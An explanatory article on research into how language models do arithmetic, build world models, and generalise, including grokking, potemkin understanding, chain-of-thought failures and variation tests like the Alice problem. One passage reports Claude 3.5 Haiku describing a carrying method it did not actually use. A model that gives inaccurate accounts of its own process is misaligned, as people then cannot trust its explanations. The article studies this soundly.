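A sum's last digit and a rough estimate of its size determine the answer exactly if the estimate is off by less than 5. If every estimate were that close, the two rules together would be an algorithm for adding numbers of this size. Whether a set of rules is a bag of heuristics or an algorithm can therefore depend on how reliably the rules cover every case.

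When asked how it got 95, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same two paths, with no carrying. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through the adjustments training made to its weights, and nothing in training required its description to match its method.

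The last-digit feature for 6 plus 9 also became active outside explicit addition problems. One case was a table of astronomical measurements, where each observation lasted about 39 minutes and one had started at minute 6, so the next number was likely to be 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model seems to get the year of publication, 1995, by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

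Neither text poses an addition problem, so the same piece of arithmetic works in very different settings, as genuine generalisation requires. The model still has to detect that addition is needed and select the numbers to add, and Lindsey and colleagues don't know how it does that.

### A small network that learned a general method

In other cases, researchers have recovered a complete algorithm from a network. The best-known example is modular addition, or addition on a circle. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

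*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the network first memorised its training examples. Its accuracy on these soon reached 100%, while its accuracy on pairs outside the training set stayed low. After much more training on the same examples, accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply. This delayed shift from memorisation to generalisation is called grokking.

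The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. It represents a number *a* by an angle of 2πka/113, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. Trigonometric identities let it combine the two inputs, for example

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

With k = 1, 55 is a turn of 55/113 of a circle and 71 is a turn of 71/113. Together they make one full turn plus 13/113, which corresponds to 13. The network gives each possible answer *c* a score of

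cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

summed over several frequencies. This is largest when *c* is the correct answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1.

One frequency is not enough in practice. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, almost as much as 13. With k = 40, a step of one number turns the angle by about 127 degrees, so 14 scores −0.61. Each frequency gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as the right one, but a suitable combination of frequencies scores the right answer clearly higher than the rest.

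The network changed gradually before its accuracy on unseen pairs suddenly jumped. Nanda and colleagues tracked this change with two kinds of measure, one taken after removing all the frequencies that the final algorithm did not use, and the other after removing only those that it did. Both changed steadily before the jump. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) divides the training into three phases: the network memorises, the circuit for the general method forms, and a cleanup removes the memorised answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the jump comes during the cleanup because until then the memorised solution adds noise that interferes with the general one.

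Weight decay, which continually pushes the network's weights towards zero during training, appears to cause the change. Memorising takes more weight for every extra example, while the trigonometric method needs the same amount however many examples there are. With enough examples, the trigonometric method can get them all right with less weight, so training under weight decay slowly shifts the network from memorising to the trigonometric method.

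*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that this explanation also predicted two effects that researchers then observed. In ungrokking, a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when training continues on a much smaller set of examples. In semi-grokking, where the two solutions are about equally efficient, the network reaches only partial accuracy on new examples. Successful predictions like these support an explanation much more strongly than its fit to the original result does.

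Grokking shows that networks trained to predict answers can do more than interpolate between stored examples. But it doesn't show that large models learn arithmetic in this way. The modular addition table has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, and the network was trained on the same examples many times. A large language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times and learns many tasks with the same weights, so training puts different pressures on what it learns.

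Arithmetic did not develop like this in Pythia-6.9B, the one large model whose training Nikankin and colleagues followed. In the versions they examined, saved between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, the rules accumulated gradually. At each stage, the rules that survived to the end already accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution of all such rules. They found no sign of an algorithm replacing the rules.

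Nikankin and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same kind of wave-like representation of numbers in large pretrained language models, though they regard it as only part of the mechanism. Even small networks can solve the same task in different ways. *Clustering and Alignment* describes two algorithms that transformers learn for modular addition, known as "Clock" and "Pizza".

### Why small transformers fail at multiplication

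Training can also fail to find an algorithm that the network can carry out. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. With standard training on questions and answers, a two-layer model got fewer than 1% of products completely right, and a twelve-layer model did no better.

The two-layer model also failed on about 99% of its 80,800 training examples, so it was not overfitting. It had neither memorised the examples nor learned to multiply, though it got about 81% of individual digits right.

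Some digits are much harder to compute than others. Bai and colleagues number the digits of the two factors from the right, as a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃. To find digit *k* of the product, one adds all the products of digits whose positions sum to *k*, plus the carry:

total(k) = Σ aᵢbⱼ (for i + j = k) + carry from digit k − 1

In long multiplication, the digit products for each position are added to the carry from the position to the right. The last digit of this total goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next position. For 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the units digit needs only one product, 1 × 5 = 5. The thousands digit needs four products, 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 = 48, plus a carry of 1, which makes 49, so the digit is 9 and the new carry is 4. The carry of 1 depends on the six products further to the right, so ten products affect the thousands digit.

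The model wrote the answer from right to left. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the leftmost. All the remaining error was in those four digits, and further training no longer reduced it. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had reached a local optimum, where no small change to the weights improves the result even though a much better solution exists.

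The same two-layer network reached 100% accuracy when trained with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, every training example included the intermediate products and running sums. The researchers then removed eight tokens of this working after each pass through the data, until only the question and answer were left. By the end, the network had to do the intermediate steps internally.

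Bai and colleagues then compared the two networks. In the successful one, heads in the first layer each attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier token. Heads in the second layer retrieved the products needed for the next digit of the answer. A probe could read the running total much more accurately from this network than from the failed one. The successful network also represented digits in a regular arrangement built from the same kind of waves as in modular addition, while the failed network showed no obvious pattern.

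If the failed network was missing the running total, training it to compute that total should help. The researchers added a second objective that rewarded the network for predicting the total at each digit, without showing it any written steps. This raised accuracy to 99%. The fix is specific to multiplication, but it confirms that the missing total was the problem. It also shows that the first network failed because of how it was trained, not because two layers were too few.

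Standard training does not always end below 1%, since Bai and colleagues mention earlier work in which a two-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on multiplication, reached 95%. They also note that some recent commercial models do multiply such numbers, perhaps by using a tool such as a calculator. University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* goes further than the experiments when it states that even state-of-the-art systems fail at the task.

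*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the explanation as well. It argues that the digits that must be combined are far apart only because a transformer reads numbers as a single line of text. If the products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, every step of long multiplication uses only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This is consistent with the finding that standard training stalls, but it suggests that the difficulty comes from how the problem is written as much as from the arithmetic.

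### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

In arithmetic, including multiplication, researchers can look for one correct procedure. For a game or a drive through a city, they check whether the network keeps track of the underlying situation, such as the position of the tiles or the driver's location. They call such an internal picture a world model.

The 15-puzzle network that Bhatia trained shows how this can go wrong. Its accuracy collapsed as the boards got easier, the opposite of how people learn, and it failed on boards one move from the end. Such boards appeared a million times in its training data, because every solution passes through one just before the end, but they hardly ever appeared as starting positions.

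The network treated the same board differently depending on whether it was given that board at the start or reached it through a series of moves, which a network with a coherent picture of the puzzle would not do. Bhatia's tests concern only the network's moves, so they do not show which internal computation caused the difference.

Vafa and colleagues studied the same kind of inconsistency on a larger scale in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on routes through New York, written as sequences of moves, and then had the models navigate between new pairs of places. They also measured whether a model treats two routes to the same place as equivalent, and whether it distinguishes routes that lead to different places.

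In a further test, they added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's move with a random legal one, and the model had to continue from there. These are the shares of journeys that reached the destination:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with noise | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
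| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A system with the true map would score 100% with or without detours. The models trained on shortest paths and on random walks were equally accurate without detours, so an ordinary test would not have shown a difference between them. Shortest paths never include what happens after a wrong turn, while random walks cover many more situations. Even so, the model trained on random walks fell to 51% when the researchers replaced 75% of its moves with the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability.

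Popular accounts tend to leave out the important difference between the rows. Brodsky reports in *How smart is machine intelligence?* that models trained on random moves did better, but concludes that the models did not understand the city's geography at all. That conclusion is too strong for a model that could cope with a detour at every second step.

A later paper, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), looked inside a navigation model to find out what fails. It imposed detours with a probability of 75%, choosing the legal move to which the model assigned the lowest probability among those that still allowed it to reach the goal in time. On 10,000 journeys, the model stopped at the goal in 63.6% of cases, made an impossible move in 25.6% and stopped somewhere else in 10.7%.

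The network kept an internal record of its position and updated it after each move. When it failed, the updates were weak and noisy, and the researchers could restore correct behaviour by editing this record directly. The forced moves did not cause a sudden loss of position. This suggests that the network had a usable map but an inaccurate record of its position on it, which is a less serious fault than having no map.

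Vafa and colleagues developed a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits, which it did very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of data on a related task, predicting the forces on the planets, and examined how it extrapolated. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should infer that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. But when the researchers searched for a formula that matched the model's predicted forces, they got a nonsensical law.

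However, a network can predict a planet's next position by fitting the shape of its orbit, without representing any force. Kepler similarly described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity. The training loss did not favour either fitting the shape or computing the force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that even a model the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens did not learn to represent forces, so more data alone did not solve the problem. The failure matters for new tasks, as Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on their test also performed better after further training on tasks that depend on the same laws.

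### Rules and algorithms in the same model

A single network can contain both kinds of solution at once. During grokking, the general method forms while the memorised answers are still in place. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another went directly from Dallas to Austin.

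The researchers tested whether the longer path was real by replacing the features for Texas with those for California, taken from a sentence about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento. This intermediate step resembles the shared representations that Chang and colleagues found in small networks trained on two-step tasks, but this model was a commercial one that had learned from ordinary text. Reasoning and shortcuts both contributed to the same correct answer, so asking which of them a model uses can be the wrong question.

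Nobody yet knows how often either kind of solution produces frontier models' answers. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes, which they call existence proofs. Their method also takes the behaviour of attention heads as given, so it cannot explain why a head attends to one word and not another. In an example about opposites, an important step occurred in how heads chose where to attend, and the method's graph did not show it.

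An attribution graph explains the choice of one token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, each depending on those before it, so tracing a single step reveals little about why the whole solution succeeded or failed. The most complete results are still for very small networks. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* named grokking as the setting where researchers had best demonstrated how to track a mechanism as it forms during training. When GPT-5.4 fails to take a car to a tyre shop, these methods cannot yet show whether it lacks a rule about needing the car or has such a rule but the short distance outweighs it.

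## Why fluent explanations are weak evidence of understanding

Researchers cannot yet trace how a frontier model reaches a whole answer, so most people judge a model's understanding by what it writes. If a model can explain that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables, they assume it can also recognise a haiku and write one. Exams rely on the same assumption, which usually holds for people.

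In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues explain why judging understanding from an explanation works for people and how it could fail for a model. People misunderstand a concept in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's middle line has eight syllables will define a haiku wrongly and write haikus with the same mistake, so one good question is enough to expose it.

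To state this precisely, let f(x) be 1 if a learner accepts x as a correct definition or example of the concept, and 0 otherwise. Let f* give the correct verdicts. A learner who understands the concept has f = f* for every x, which is far too much to check. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions that makes the check unnecessary. For every f that a person might have,

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in the keystone set, then f = f*

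This guarantee covers only the misunderstandings that people have. A language model might have others, and could then answer every keystone question correctly but get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

A model's training text gives some reason to expect this. Definitions of "haiku" appear online many times in similar words, so a model can learn to define the word just by predicting the next word. But nobody has written down the syllable count of a line that the model has just composed. If familiar tasks are easier for models, defining a well-known concept should be easier than applying it to something new. Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often the definitions occur in training text, so this is only a possible explanation of their results.

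### Being good at language and being good at thinking

People also tend to assume that anything that writes well must think well. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, call this a fallacy and distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, such as that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" even though the nearest noun is singular, or that English allows "a beautiful five days" but not "a days". Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and a sense of what other people are thinking.

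The distinction comes from brain research. The regions that process language respond when people read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or follow a logical argument. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models up to GPT-4 had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. The earlier GPT-2 already wrote grammatical sentences, though they often made little sense. The researchers concluded that next-word prediction is enough for a model to master formal competence but not necessarily functional competence.

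*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) disputes the argument from the brain. It argues that language and thought need not have developed separately, even if adults use separate mechanisms for them. *Large Language Models* (2023) considers the distinction useful whether or not one accepts the evidence from the brain. Facts about the brain do not settle how a neural network is organised. Mahowald and colleagues acknowledge that people have put much of their knowledge and reasoning into words, so models can learn a good deal of it from text. Their distinction is a reason not to infer reasoning from fluency, but it does not predict which kinds of reasoning a model will lack.

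### Defining a concept and applying it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to decide whether something was an example of a concept, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for concepts that a model had defined correctly.

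| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write text that followed the scheme, it generated words that did not rhyme, then correctly classified them as not rhyming.

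A model might fail like this because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept. To check, the researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query to classify what it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did so 2% of the time or less. Yet DeepSeek R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, so a model can be consistent and still apply concepts badly.

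The published figures look worse than those in the table. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that guessing would score 1, which turned 27.5% into a "potemkin rate" of 0.55. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that doubling looks like a way to inflate the numbers and makes the paper's tables confusing. It adds that people also fail to apply what they know, even if the gap is smaller than in language models.

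The second objection matters more because the argument depends on a contrast with people. Mancoridis and colleagues answer it with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they give no human error rates on the same questions. Some of the questions may be hard for people too, such as whether a post from a Reddit forum shows a particular psychological bias, where experts' judgements served as the answer key.

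The researchers also considered whether a definition is too weak a test, since a student can recite a formula without being able to use it. When they required some correct classifications as well as the definition, the models' later performance was only modestly better. But a model counted as understanding a concept only if it answered all ten further questions correctly. A model that answered each question correctly 95% of the time would still fail about 40% of the time, since 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

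An automatic version of the test produced a higher potemkin rate of 0.62, again after doubling. Each model wrote new questions related to a benchmark question it had answered correctly. It answered them, sometimes with deliberate mistakes, and then marked the answers in a separate query. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound because any disagreement reveals a misunderstanding in either the answer or the marking. That argument treats every slip as a failure to understand. It also fits poorly with the earlier check, since o3-mini almost never contradicted itself about its own examples but gave the wrong mark 33% of the time here.

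The error rates in the table are still too high for a correct definition to reliably show that these seven models could use a concept. No one has measured whether people who define the concepts equally well would do much better.

A more recent study, *KLEAR* (2026), controls for knowledge differently, by keeping the knowledge a question requires fixed and varying how much the model has to apply it. As the questions required more application, the share of application failures rose from 37.3% to 76.9% for three Korean language models. Some increase is expected, because a question that requires more application gives a model more chances to fail at it.

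### Chains of thought on unfamiliar tasks

A chain of thought looks like better evidence of understanding than a definition does, because it applies to the question at hand. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could still write correct steps when the task differed from their training. They trained the models from scratch, to control exactly what the models had seen, on two operations with strings of letters. One is the rot-13 shift, which turns ABCD into NOPQ, and the other moves the first letter to the end, which turns ABCD into BCDA. Each task applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote the intermediate result before the answer.

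The model got the whole chain right 100% of the time on combinations of operations that had appeared in training. After training on three of the four combinations, it got only 0.01% right on the fourth, which was moving the first letter to the end twice. When the training had included only one of the operations, it got none of the new combinations right.

On the unseen double rotation, the model's written reasoning was correct 100% of the time, but its answer almost never was. This was possible because, with two operations, the reasoning contains only one intermediate result, the output of the first operation. For ABCD, the model would correctly write BCDA, then shift each letter 13 places in the alphabet instead of rotating again, which gives OPQN instead of CDAB. These errors suggest that the model was following the most similar combination of operations it knew.

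The reverse also happened when a model trained only to shift letters along the alphabet and then rotate their order had to rotate first. Its reasoning was always wrong, but its answers were always right. It presumably kept the order it knew, which gives the same result (ABCD becomes OPQN either way). Anyone who graded only the answers would have concluded that it had learned the new combination.

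Changes in length had a similar effect. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make four. Models trained only on tasks with a certain number of steps failed on tasks with a different number. Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the prompt also lowered accuracy, mostly when the change affected the letters or the names of the operations. This drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of pattern matching, because changing a letter in the string can change the problem.

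Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem, which in simplified form is

test error ≤ training error + 2B × D + a term that shrinks with more data

Here B is the largest possible error on one example, and D is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The theorem limits how bad performance can get but does not prove that it must get worse. Once D reaches one half, the limit is at least B, which no model's error can exceed anyway. The evidence that models fail on unfamiliar tasks therefore has to come from the experiments.

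Zhao and colleagues found similar results in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, so they were not limited to tiny models. These models were trained on nothing else, and their training gave them no reason to learn that operations can be combined freely. Large pretrained models have seen thousands of procedures combined in many ways, yet two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, showed similar trends after fine-tuning on the same kind of data.

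This reply only partly answers the objection. A fine-tuned model may learn to imitate the narrow examples even if it could have reasoned about the same task in plain English. The models also adapted quickly to a previously unseen combination once examples of it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. They may already have been able to carry out each operation and needed only a few examples of the new combination. Either way, the results show that correct steps on familiar tasks do not guarantee correct steps on new ones, but not how often large models fail like this.

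Such evidence can go out of date quickly. The Decoder reported in 2025 that the researchers had described a Gemini model that correctly worked out that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that it was a normal year. When the reporter tried the question, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered correctly.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested full-sized reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

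The models included o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The last two were each compared with a version that did not reason first. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, but reasoning helped on puzzles of medium size. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero for every model. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. They also wrote shorter chains of thought as the puzzles approached this size, although they were well below their length limit.

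In both puzzles where the researchers gave the models the algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as they did without it. Having a correct description of the procedure was therefore not enough for these models to carry it out.

Lawsen (2025) replies in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment measured limits on output more than limits on reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks need more than 80,000 tokens, while Claude and DeepSeek were allowed at most 64,000. But 8 disks need only about 2,550, and Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before the limit. He argues that they chose to stop early, and quotes one that broke off to avoid making its answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues respond that the first wrong move usually came well before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks. A model that was only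 saving space would not have made an illegal move by then.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models could state the method, which was not really in doubt. Shojaee and colleagues point out that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so writing one is closer to giving a definition than to applying it.

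Another possible explanation is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution falls steeply with the number of disks:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A collapse in accuracy therefore does not require a sudden loss of ability. Shojaee and colleagues tested one source of error by making DeepSeek R1 always choose the most probable next token. It still collapsed at 8 disks, where it had scored 18.2% with the usual random sampling. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but the model could still have made occasional mistakes for other reasons. However, a constant error rate does not easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12.

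Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was more damaging. In this puzzle, pairs made up of an actor and an agent must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there too. The original experiment included cases with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which are impossible to solve, and counted the models' answers as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version. They say their conclusion still holds because models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

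In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, each request gave the model the current position and asked for only the next few moves. The model still struggled from around 8 disks, so the length of a single reply was not the cause. Small errors could still have added up, because the complete solution was as long as before.

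The number of moves a puzzle takes is a poor measure of its difficulty. In River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people. These puzzles are long but easy, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat that held three people, so few sequences of moves work.

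The reruns don't overturn the Tower of Hanoi result for reasoning models from early and mid-2025, but they don't explain it either. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models did worse on River Crossing than on the Tower of Hanoi because River Crossing examples are rarer online. They did not measure this, and models could also have done worse because legal crossings are hard to find. *LEAD* (2026) later gave models the best strategy and asked them to write out the position after every move, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake about where the disks are.

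A model's writing may change little when its solution fails, as an example from *BeyondBench* (2025) shows. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 7 disks. Its moves were correct up to move 22, but at move 23 it placed a larger disk on a smaller one. It continued in the same orderly format for another 40 moves, many of them illegal. After move 63 it wrote that the puzzle was solved, although any correct solution takes at least 127 moves.

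### Correct steps followed by a wrong answer

Rao and colleagues found cases where a model reasoned correctly and still gave the wrong answer, so checking every step does not solve the problem. On problems with seven applications of a logical operator, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 wrong. In all 31, it correctly worked out that the result was "true" and then answered "false".

The information needed for the right answer was in the text. When the researchers showed Claude its own reasoning in a new conversation and asked what the last step had given, it was right all 31 times. GPT-4o was right 30 times. On a separate set of 300 problems, Claude had made 34 errors, but it made none when a prompt made it look up each step in the operator's definition.

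Rao and colleagues suggest that Claude tended to answer "false" when a long chain made it uncertain. They did not test this explanation directly, and it does not easily explain why the problem nearly vanished with eight applications. The finding is also narrow, since GPT-4o made no errors with seven applications, although Claude made the same kind of mistake in 17 of its 19 errors on problems that mixed several operators. Still, these cases would have misled anyone who trusts an answer because the reasoning above it is sound.

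### When written steps carry the computation

A correct explanation shows that a model has learned the relevant facts or methods well enough to state them, and it may help a person check the answer. It is weaker evidence of how the model reached that answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it explained an addition, but it had used a different method.

Written steps can also be part of how a model finds the answer, because each new token depends on the text already written. In another experiment, Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4o's usual brief answers with answers where it had to show its reasoning. One task used TARN, an invented operator that gives "true" only when both values are false. When problems applied TARN twice, showing the reasoning raised accuracy from 33% to 100%. On AND, the model was already right every time with a one-word answer, so writing an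 average of 361 tokens did not improve its accuracy. Written reasoning was necessary only for TARN, though the reasoning for the two operators may look much the same.

How much written steps help therefore depends on the task as well as the model. They should help most when a problem requires intermediate results that the model cannot reliably work out before it starts writing. Small networks trained on two-step and three-step tasks likewise needed less data when they wrote out the hidden values.

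Researchers can test whether an answer depends on its written steps by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in a 2023 study, which Zhao and colleagues cite, and found that models often gave the same final answer even after the researchers corrupted or removed some of the steps.

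## Testing generalisation by changing the problem but not its difficulty

In a variation test, researchers change a problem's surface or details but keep its logic and difficulty, then check whether the model still succeeds. Anyone who can work out the change from a £10 note after buying three £2 sandwiches can also do it for four £1 pens. A model that follows the structure of a problem should likewise do about equally well on every version, so a clear drop in accuracy needs explaining.

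A drop in performance on the new version of a problem can have several causes. The model may have memorised the original question or relied on a pattern that doesn't extend to the new version. The new version may also be harder than it looks, or the model may have refused to answer or run out of space.

### Alice's brother

Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is her brother's sister too. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave dozens of models four versions of this problem:

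1. 3 brothers and 6 sisters (answer 7)
2. 2 sisters and 4 brothers (answer 3)
3. 4 sisters and 1 brother (answer 5)
4. 4 brothers and 1 sister (answer 2)

The June 2023 release of GPT-4 answered each version 60 times. It was right almost every time on version 4 and almost never on version 3, whether the prompt encouraged careful thinking, gave no such advice or allowed only the final answer.

Chance can't explain a swing of this size. If a model has probability p of answering correctly, its measured accuracy over n attempts has a standard error of

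√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 60 attempts this is at most 6.5 percentage points. Versions 3 and 4 also differ in whether the sisters or the brothers come first, so the numbers may not be the only cause. But neither the numbers nor the order should matter to someone who understands the problem.

Averaging over the versions would have hidden the swing. On prompts that let the models write out their reasoning, GPT-4 averaged 48%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4o 59%, which could be mistaken for moderate ability on every version. Most of the other models averaged below 40%, and many never gave a right answer. A model that always fails shows no swing, so the test shows only that it can't solve the problem.

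To find out whether the models had simply misread the question, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening sentence and asked something easier:

| Control question | Answer | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Family relations |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Choosing and doing the addition |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl |

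They chose the numbers so that the answers were again 7, 3, 5 and 2. Models that had failed the original did well on all three controls, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The third control is the most informative because it needs the same sum as the original, with Alice included.

The controls don't test the one step that is unique to the original problem, looking at the family from the brother's side. That step may have been hard for the models, but it is the same in all four versions, so its difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 nearly always managed it in one version and almost never in another. GPT-4's method must have depended on surface details. Nezhurina and colleagues did not measure whether it did better on the versions that resembled its training text.

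### How reasoning models did

The Alice problem had been public for months when the researchers tested reasoning models, so they used newer, related problems. In one, Alice has some male and some female friends, everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else, and nobody has other friends. The question is how many female friends a male friend of Alice has. The table compares accuracy on this problem with accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students.

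| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0% | 7.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

Reasoning helped a lot. Across the friends problem and two harder related problems, the largest models without it, such as Llama 3.1 405B, scored well below 20%. But most of the reasoning models' scores still varied widely between versions that differed only in such details. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were the most consistent, with averages above 70%. Yet even o1-preview scored below 60% on one version of a problem about circles of colleagues and above 80% on another, though only one number had changed.

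All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Nezhurina and colleagues describe the original problem as easy for adults, and arguably for children, but don't report human scores. If people often forgot to count Alice, the models' low averages would be less damning. The swings in scores between versions of the problem would still need explaining, unless people's scores showed similar swings.

### Grade-school mathematics in 2024

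An earlier variation test was broader but found smaller effects. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used questions from GSM8K, a 2021 set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems on which developers reported scores for years. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They then filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 test sets of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them.

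Changing names made little difference on average, while changing numbers lowered accuracy more. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, as one would expect if some of the originals had leaked into the training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also treated the spread in scores between test sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. But if a model had an 80% chance of solving each question, whatever the names and numbers, its score on 100 questions would have a standard error of 4 points. Over 50 sets, its best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points, or somewhat less if some questions were easier than others. Random slips could produce the whole spread, so only the shift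 in the average is evidence of fragile reasoning.

A second test, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185.

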